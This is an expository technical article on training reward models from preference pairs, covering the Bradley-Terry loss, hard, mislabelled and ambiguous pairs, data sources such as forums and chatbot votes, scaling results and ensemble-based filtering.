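# Scaling and filtering preference data for reward models, and checking for bias toward easy examples

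## What a reward model learns from a comparison, and what makes a comparison hard

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use it to steer other language models because nobody can write a rule for most of what people want from an answer. Almost anyone can say which of two answers is better, though, so the training data consists of comparisons. Each comparison, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

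Collections of such pairs are now too large for people to check by hand. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, using models to make most of the decisions about which to keep. A model that screens pairs relies almost entirely on whether its own scores conflict with the label. A conflict can mean that the label is wrong, that the label is right but the pair is too hard for the model to judge, or that the question has no right label.

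*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The chosen response explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat both alive and dead until someone looks. The rejected response is identical except that it wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is a link between particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a third response that made the same mistake but added a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. The margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is 0.01 against the short wrong answer and −0.18 against the longer one.

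### From scores to a probability and a loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects two scores to one label. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons, which turns the margin $m$ into a probability that the chosen response wins:

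$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

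The size of the derivative, $\sigma(-m)$, is the weight on a pair's contribution to the model's update. It equals the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being the better one. Three example margins show how the weight changes.

| Margin | Probability for the chosen response | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
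| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The pair with a margin of −1 gets about fifteen times the weight of the pair with a margin of 3, whatever the reason for the negative margin. If the pair is hard and correctly labelled, a weight of 0.731 is what the developer wants, because the model has something to learn from it, but the same weight on a wrong label moves the model away from a correct judgement. This problem is worse for good models. If someone swaps the labels on the pair with a margin of 3, the margin becomes −3, the loss rises to 3.05 and the weight rises to 0.95, so the wrong labels that the model was best placed to reject get the most weight.

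The formula also uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every probability unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A score of 4.48 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparing it with a score for another prompt is risky.

### What developers do with the scores

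*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses of a reward model, reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text roughly like its training data. Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

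Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement learning objective with its drift penalty, whose best policy has a known formula, and solve that formula for the reward. This gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy's own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels in any margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps the same form. The log-ratio is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model did. The gradient weight also keeps its form, so the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly still get the most weight. But a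 DPO policy that starts as a copy of its reference has a margin of zero on every pair, so its margins measure how far it has moved and leave out what it had learned beforehand. This is one reason to keep results on DPO policies separate from results on reward models. A DPO policy can still act as a judge if the reference model is available. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found 62.1% accuracy for a DPO model trained on a well-known dataset, 60.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, and 54.4% for the DPO model without its reference.

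### Hard, mislabelled and ambiguous pairs

The cat question is a hard pair because it has a correct answer that a particular judge gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. The definition has to include the judge because anyone who has taken a course in quantum mechanics would label that pair in seconds.

A mislabelled pair has a label that contradicts the preference the dataset is meant to record, and the share of such pairs is the label noise. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *JudgeBench*, where they built pairs from exam and contest questions with known answers. An automatic checker compared each response with the answer key and marked some correct responses wrong because of their formatting. For example, a response that gives 0.5 where the key has 1/2 could enter the dataset as the rejected half of a pair. A reward model that scores the mathematics correctly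 would then rate the two responses about equally, or rate the rejected one higher. Tan and colleagues had a second model grade every response and dropped those on which it and the checker disagreed. They read through the disagreements and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

Human raters mislabel comparisons too. Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions they may favour the response that is longer or merely sounds plausible. If a rater did that with the cat question and marked the padded wrong answer as chosen, the label would agree with URM-LLaMa-3-8B's scores, with a margin of +0.18. When the model and the rater share a weakness, the margin makes a wrong label look correct.

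When a pair is ambiguous, careful people disagree or have no preference, and no single label is correct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects many such pairs. In one, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Annotators disagreed over length. In another, the user had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted it explained, and annotators disagreed over how technical the explanation should be.

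The Bradley-Terry loss cannot distinguish ambiguity from noise. If 70 of every 100 labels on a kind of pair favour one response, the margin that minimises the loss is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This margin is the same whether 30% of careful readers prefer the other response or all careful readers agree but 30% of the labels are mistakes.

In practice, reward models often score one response well above the other even when the pair is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators rate each response from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where different annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. On MultiPref, another dataset, a strong public reward model gave its higher-scored response a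 probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most of them called a tie. Searching for small margins will therefore find some ambiguous pairs but miss many.

### How far people agree

The frequency of ambiguity depends on the pairs and on what annotators are asked. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. Most of these disagreements were due to taste or a vague prompt. Length was a factor in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response were a factor in only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

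Raw agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Researchers therefore report statistics such as kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Some teams deliberately collect close pairs and label them by vote. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected pairs of research reports for over 5,000 queries, had at least three people with a master's degree or higher compare each pair, and used the majority's choice as the label. They kept only the two best reports for each query because they believed a model learns less from pairs that are easy to tell apart.

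Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether two answers differ in quality at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 answer pairs with ties allowed, and their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. Where both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. A protocol that forbids ties makes annotators choose almost at random in many of those cases and records their choices as preferences.

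People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the lower consistency for weak preferences fits other evidence.

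These rates limit measured accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each judgement errs independently. If each judgement is right 80% of the time, two judgements will match 68% of the time, as in the repeated comparisons. A perfect reward model would then score 80% when tested against single judgements and about 90% against the majority of three. The first assumption is generous, because ambiguous pairs have no right answer.

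### Ways to measure difficulty

Six measures of difficulty are in use. All of them pick up something besides difficulty.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | Subtract the rejected score from the chosen score under one reward model | Hard, mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, along with the model's own biases |
| Loss on held-out pairs | Train on part of the data and compute the loss on the rest | The same, plus topics that were rare in the training part |
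| Order of learning | Note the training step after which the model keeps ranking the pair correctly | Pairs the model learns late and wrong labels it ought never to learn |
| Disagreement among annotators | Collect several labels per pair | Hard questions, matters of taste and careless work |
| Disagreement among models | Collect verdicts from several models | Difficulty and differences in training; it misses errors the models share |
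| Strength of stated preference | Ask annotators how much better the chosen response is | The size of a difference and the ease of seeing it |

The loss on a single pair is a function of its margin, so the two carry the same information. Both can mislead if the model trained on that pair, because a large model can memorise a wrong label and then show a large margin for it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, therefore measured loss only on pairs the model had not seen. They split the data in half, trained a DPO policy on each half and scored the opposite half, repeating this for three different splits. They also recorded the order of learning, defined as the step after which the implicit-reward margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Averaged over runs, the two measures ranked pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of four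 models. Loss takes far less compute to measure, because the order of learning requires a fresh evaluation after every update.

Gao and colleagues also found that 40 runs with different models and training samples learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, and took this as a sign that some pairs are inherently difficult. Mislabelling could also explain the stable order, because a wrong label stays wrong from run to run, so mislabelled pairs would be learned late every time. To test that explanation, they flipped the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, and the policy trained on the result did no better. Flipping a whole block improves the labels only if more than half of them were wrong, so the result rules out a block made up mostly of errors but not one in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. The dataset also had a reputation for clean labels.

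Disagreement among models is easy to collect, and it is the basis for filters that keep a pair when several models endorse its label. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged the same 2,400 answers to legal questions. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower than for the other qualities they rated. This happens when most answers get the same verdict, which makes chance agreement common. Models also tend to have common origins. Liu and colleagues found in their Skywork work that 16 of the top 20 reward models on one leading benchmark used the same base model or very similar training data. Agreement among such models is much weaker evidence for a label than agreement among 16 independent models would be.

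Strength of stated preference is the measure of difficulty with the longest record. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose a response and then rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness. The models are old, but the table of their accuracy is still the clearest of its kind.

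| Stated preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Accuracy falls almost to 50%, the level of guessing, on the pairs with the weakest preferences. Annotators also agreed less with each other on closer pairs, so part of the drop comes from the labels. Even for strong preferences, difficulty depends on which model is judging. The safety model reached only 64.6% accuracy on helpfulness pairs where annotators rated one response significantly better. Meta also used the ratings in training, subtracting an extra amount from the margin inside the loss. This amount was larger for stronger preferences, so the model had to separate clear pairs further. The change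 helped most on pairs that were already easy to separate. A strong preference can still be hard for a model to learn. A physicist would call the correct cat answer significantly better, but the reward model scored the two answers only 0.01 apart.

### The benchmarks

Six test sets recur in work on filtering preference data.

- *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety.
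- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, so that guessing scores 25%; a section called Ties uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.
- RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting.
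- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, joins 16,038 votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website to 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, whose correctness a program can check.
- RMB, from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), covers 49 kinds of real request with over 18,000 pairs and a best-of-N test; GPT-4 supplied the labels, which matched human judgement on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.
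- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one model, GPT-4o, wrote both a correct response and a subtly wrong one.

The same reward model can score very differently on these sets. One of the Skywork models with 8 billion parameters gets 93.7% on RewardBench but 70.6% on PPE's human votes, which are noisy. Scores also predict some uses better than others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses, and the results correlated at 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, all those with middling scores or better generally produced similar policies. But results dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark, when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did (Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, though both descend from the same base model) or had trained on different prompts.

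RM-Bench calls a comparison hard when the wrong response has the more attractive style, for instance when a detailed, formatted wrong answer is paired with a short correct one. A comparison is easy when the style favours the correct response, and normal when the styles match. The same facts and the same mistake appear at all three levels. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on average when the benchmark came out, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. But SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a judge, scored 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%, so it did best on the hard comparisons. A small margin depends on one model's scores for a pair, so a model can still score the two responses far apart on a pair that RM-Bench calls hard.

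## Gathering a large pool, and what more data does before filtering

Paid datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons, because a person has to read two answers for each label. Larger pools take their labels from existing records, such as votes and test runs, or from another model. Each source favours some responses for reasons other than quality, and a reward model trained on the pool learns those biases too.

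### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators follow written guidelines, which seem to keep length and formatting from swaying them. When Wang and colleagues tested their WorldPM reward models, correcting for length and formatting hardly changed the loss on HelpSteer2, whose annotators had guidelines and quality checks, but changed it considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. However, paid annotation is expensive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 human-annotated samples, far fewer than the votes a free website attracts.

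Visitors to such a website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The French government runs one called compar:IA, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education account for 32% of its prompts. The release terms forbid training on responses from proprietary models and from some open-weight ones.

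These voters respond to presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 127,092 of the French votes, with terms for which model wrote each response and for 13 features of its form. A lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 16.8% for variety of vocabulary and 8.3% for length. Voters may still have chosen well, since a bolded answer may also be better organised. Adjusting the rankings for style did not improve their match with outside benchmarks enough to show that the adjusted rankings measure capability. Discarding every vote for the response with more bold text would therefore probably remove good labels along with bad ones.

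Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, derived labels from chatbot users' follow-up messages. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The final dataset has 186,000 rated responses, and the team trained the reward model to predict the rating because the data contain no pairs. Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the team corrected the labels for 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had apparently learned to penalize refusals in general. At any given dataset size, data from ten times as many users trained a better reward model.

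Models can score responses for the price of running them, but their labels reflect their own preferences. Descriptions of datasets don't always make clear that some labels come from models. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes its base mixture of 268,000 examples as human preference data, but the mixture includes UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4.

For code, running tests can supply the preference labels. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 24,000 programming problems that had verified tests. They collected solutions of widely varying quality that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, and paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one. In their comparison, reward models did worse when trained with an earlier recipe that counted a solution as correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests. Formatting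 such as bold text doesn't affect test results, but a set of tests that misses some errors will pass incorrect programs, which then enter the pool as chosen responses.

Park and colleagues built pairs with deliberately flawed responses to counter six biases of LLM judges, including a preference for long answers and for answers full of specific details. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write responses with a specified fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. They also had a strong model answer a slightly different question, which produced polished answers that missed the point. Because they knew in advance which response was worse, they could treat a judge's mistake as a sign of difficulty, and they discarded pairs that two judges both got right. This step and the removal of badly generated responses together cut about 60% of the candidates. A consistency filter using the same two judges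 would have kept exactly the pairs that the difficulty step discarded.

The datasets differ in size by a factor of several thousand.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (2024) | Deliberate errors | 8,504 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Paid annotators | Over 40,000 samples |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Ratings by GPT-4 | About 100,000 pairs, as WorldPM used it |
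| LMArena release (July 2025) | Chatbot votes | 140,000 conversations |
| WildReward's training set (February 2026) | Follow-up messages | 186,000 rated responses |
| compar:IA release (July 2026) | Chatbot votes | About 208,000 reactions across 641,277 turns |
| WorldPM (2025) | Forum votes | About 15 million pairs |
| Skywork's pool (2025) | People and models | 40 million pairs |

### Making more pairs

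The simplest way to enlarge a pool is to sample more responses to the same prompts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300,000 pairs. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs and also served as the standard of true quality. The team trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs and measured how much a policy improved when it optimised against them. The improvement followed

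$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is how far the policy may drift from its starting point, measured as KL divergence.

The logarithm comes from selecting the best response. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which is odd for a reward model, since it is meant to generalise. The formula still fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

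If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 increases the gain by 40%, and another hundredfold increase in pairs adds 17%. These figures apply when the policy is allowed to drift far enough to use the extra data. They also assume that labels are either perfect or randomly wrong, so a pool with a consistent bias could do worse.

Ranking the responses to a prompt gives many more pairs, because a list of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five responses give 10 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Developers who train policies with DPO usually keep only the pair with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which makes the pool easy before any filter runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of 5 by 2.33, and the best and worst of 200 by 5.49.

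*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) plots a Skywork reward model's scores for 400 responses to one prompt. The scores have roughly this shape, with a standard deviation of 3.69. The best and worst of 200 such responses would have a margin of about 20, which gives the pair a gradient weight of about two billionths under that model. A consistency filter using the same model would also keep every such pair, because the model's own scores set the labels.

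Xiao and colleagues tested what this does to DPO policies. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve the policies and sometimes made them worse. They then picked seven points in the score distribution, from lowest to highest, and trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, pairing the best response with the worst gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the worst response with one that scored two standard deviations below the mean raised this to 48.1%. Very close pairs also did badly, with a win rate of 25.9% when the best response was paired with one that scored two standard deviations above the mean. The team recorded training loss for six sets, and the set pairing best with worst had the lowest. This fits the idea that these pairs are easy, and the team suspected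 overfitting.

A pool can also grow by pseudo-labelling, in which a reward model labels new pairs. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first train a model on a small labelled set. The model then picks a winner in each unlabelled pair, and they add the pair to the training set if the model gives that winner a probability of at least 0.8. For a Bradley-Terry model, this would mean a reward margin of at least 1.39. They retrain the model on the labelled and accepted pairs, then repeat the cycle. They argue that accepting every pair would leave the model unchanged, because it would only relearn its own judgements.

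Three rounds improved all three of their models on RewardBench. "Chat Hard" is the benchmark's section of difficult chat pairs. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Average before | Average after | Average with all labels | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
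| PairRM (0.4B) | None added | 58.0 | 70.1 | Not tested | 53.3 | 43.0 |

The larger model nearly matched full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels. The two smaller ones did not improve on the hardest chat pairs, and PairRM lost ten points. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between sections of the benchmark, one favouring long answers and the other short ones. The confidence threshold, which favours easy pairs, may have contributed. The test conditions were also favourable for the first two models, since their "unlabelled" pairs came from existing preference datasets with the labels hidden.

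Later methods change who or what gives the label. *PerSPL* (2026) labels pairs separately for each user and refits its confidence estimates on that user's real labels. It resets the reward model to random values before each round, so an early mistake can survive only in the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) fits a linear probe, a simple classifier, to a model's internal activations. The probe recovered preferences that direct prompting of small models did not, and it beat a larger trained classifier in two of three settings. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) extends thresholds to policy training, where it labels unpaired responses. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates pairs directly as embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent text. This avoids writing and labelling responses,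 but it leaves no text for a person to check.

### The first cleaning

Some pairs are useless whatever their label, so a developer can remove them without judging which response is better. On forums, this step removes most of the raw data, because a pair needs two replies with different vote totals and most StackExchange posts have only one reply.

Chat logs need more care, because the text in the file may differ from the text the user judged. In 11.2% of the French votes, the conversation continued after the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues cut each response off at that point, removed any hidden reasoning between a model's reasoning markers, and dropped comparisons with no visible response. They also dropped ties, which suits a ranking of models but removes evidence of ambiguity. For code, a parser can find broken programs. During reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues rejected responses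 with invalid syntax or several separate code blocks, and the same check would work on a pool.

Two identical responses always get the same score, so their gradients cancel and a Bradley-Terry model learns nothing from the pair. Aouad and colleagues removed such pairs and repeated ones. Repeated pairs do more harm because they give one comparison the weight of several, and merging public datasets produces many of them. Park and colleagues' base mixture draws on UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, all of which are also in the 700,000 examples that He and colleagues used. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also includes UltraFeedback in its 130,000 examples.

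Hashing the text after normalizing case and spacing finds exact copies. Finding near copies requires a measure of overlap, such as the share of word sequences that two texts have in common. If two copies have opposite labels, the pair may be ambiguous, so the conflict is worth recording before either copy is deleted. All pairs from one prompt should go to the same side of the split between training and validation. Otherwise the validation loss partly measures memorization, and with 300 pairs per prompt this effect could be large.

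Overlap with test sets makes a pool look better than it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) excludes RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench because they date from 2024 and its base models came out in January 2025. This guards against overlap with the base models' training data, but a preference pool is often newer than the benchmarks, so it needs its own search for test prompts. The search should also cover the datasets that the benchmarks drew their questions from. For example, PPE and RM-Bench both use math problems from the public MATH dataset, so a pool built on the same problems could overlap with both.

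### WorldPM: 15 million forum pairs

WorldPM is the fullest study of what happens as a pool grows before anyone filters it by quality. Wang and colleagues collected questions and replies from Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, a network of specialist question-and-answer sites. For each question, they sampled two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with more votes as chosen. On StackExchange, they added one vote to a reply if the asker had accepted it.

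To choose a forum, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for comparison.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, correctness | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
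| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 60.2 |

StackExchange performed best on every test, and its mathematics site alone did about as well as the whole network, so the choice of forum evidently mattered far more than the range of topics.

The team also sorted StackExchange pairs by the size of the vote lead and trained on each group separately, because a one-vote lead looks like weak evidence. They concluded that the size of the lead makes no difference, though the results were somewhat mixed. Training on pairs one or two votes apart gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 85.2% for pairs at least 11 votes apart. On RM-Bench, training on the closer pairs gave the better result, 75.2% to 71.1%. No group was best on every test, so discarding close votes would have lost data for no clear benefit. A lead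 also depends on how many people saw the question, so it is a poor measure of how strongly they preferred the reply.

In the main experiment, the team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test.

Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that is well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. WorldPM's loss on these tests fell as a power law in the amount of training data at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same fraction. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports a power law, in model size and compute, for a reward model that learns to tell policies apart. That result is for validation loss, whereas WorldPM's tests came from entirely different sources than its training pairs.

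On objective tests, which have checkable answers in mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, the benefit depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved weakly on two and got worse on some harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. A team that tried extra forum data only on a small model could easily conclude that the data was worthless.

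On subjective tests, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more data brought no downward trend at any size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. Early in training, their models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen reply was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy then rose on the pairs with shorter chosen replies and held steady on the others, so the models were gradually relying less on length. If voters and GPT-4 still favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that stops favouring them will agree with those judges less.

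The team tested the explanation by fitting a formula that predicts each label from the reward model's margin and the differences in length and formatting. With this correction, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on human preferences, so style had been hiding a benefit of size. But loss still did not fall as the training data grew. HelpSteer2 also counts against the explanation, because the correction hardly mattered there and extra data still did not help.

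Disagreement between people may account for much of the rest. If 70% of readers prefer one response in every pair, a perfect model still has a loss of 0.61, while guessing gives 0.69, so the loss has little room to fall. Some test labels are also wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a+c$ divides $b+d$. The user preferred a "proof" of this false statement to a response with a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM correctly scored the rejected response higher, at 0.76 against −1.84, but the test counts this as an error.

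The forum pairs also worked as a first stage of training before smaller preference datasets. When the second stage used 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, training on the forum pairs first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Park and colleagues' deliberate errors from 78.9% to 86.6%. When the second stage used 800,000 pairs, the gain shrank to about two points. In the Skywork study, however, adding uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

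## Screening pairs automatically

After the first cleaning, a pool still contains wrong labels, ambiguous pairs and hard pairs. Developers sort these by giving each pair a score. The five main kinds of score all rely on a model's judgement, so a bad score means only that the label differs from that judgement.

| Method | Input beyond the pair | Score | Usual rule | Work per pair | Typical error |
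|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model agreement | One or more reward models | Margin, or mean margin | Keep if positive | Two scorings per model | Drops hard pairs; keeps errors the models share |
| LLM judge | A strong chat model and instructions | Votes for the label | Keep on a majority | Two or more long readings, each with a written verdict | Rewards style or position |
| Margin threshold | One or more margins and a cut-off | Margin, or a combined probability | Keep above a cut, or within a range | Two scorings per source | Drops correct pairs that are close |
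| Pointwise V-information | A small model trained on the pool | Bits gained by reading the text | Drop below zero | One or two passes through a small model | Treats what the small model can't learn as useless |
| Influence on the target model | The model in training and a validation set | Effect on validation loss | Keep the middle range | About 7 seconds, or 0.06 with a substitute, for a 1-billion-parameter model | Copies the faults of the validation set |

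### Agreement with reward models

The simplest consistency filter runs a reward model on both responses and keeps the pair if the chosen response scores higher. A single model's score depends partly on random variation in its training, and averaging scores from several models reduces this effect.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, gave the method its standard form. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten saw the same pairs in different orders. For pair $i$, with margin $m_{i,k}$ under model $k$, they computed the mean and the spread:

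$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_{i,k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(m_{i,k}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

They call the mean the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. One pair, in which the user wanted help with a running routine and both replies asked what kind, had a mean of 0.003. Another pair, in which the chosen reply refused to give out a singer's home address, had a mean of 9.16.

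The spread was largest at the two extremes of preference strength. This spread is less useful for finding errors, because ten models with the same data and design make mostly the same mistakes. A pair about studying for a test had a mean of −5.86 and a spread of only 0.75. The low spread shows that the order of training hardly affected the models' preference, but it doesn't show whether that preference was correct.

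As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set and compared its labels with the original ones in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. The researchers also split the training set into tenths by preference strength and trained a reward model from scratch on each. On the validation set, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Models trained on the other tenths did better than guessing, though the highest tenth did not produce the best model.

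A result below 50% means that the preferences in the lowest-ranked pairs tend to contradict those in most of the dataset. Either careless labelling or a minority of annotators with consistent but different tastes would produce this result, and the ensemble can't distinguish between the two causes.

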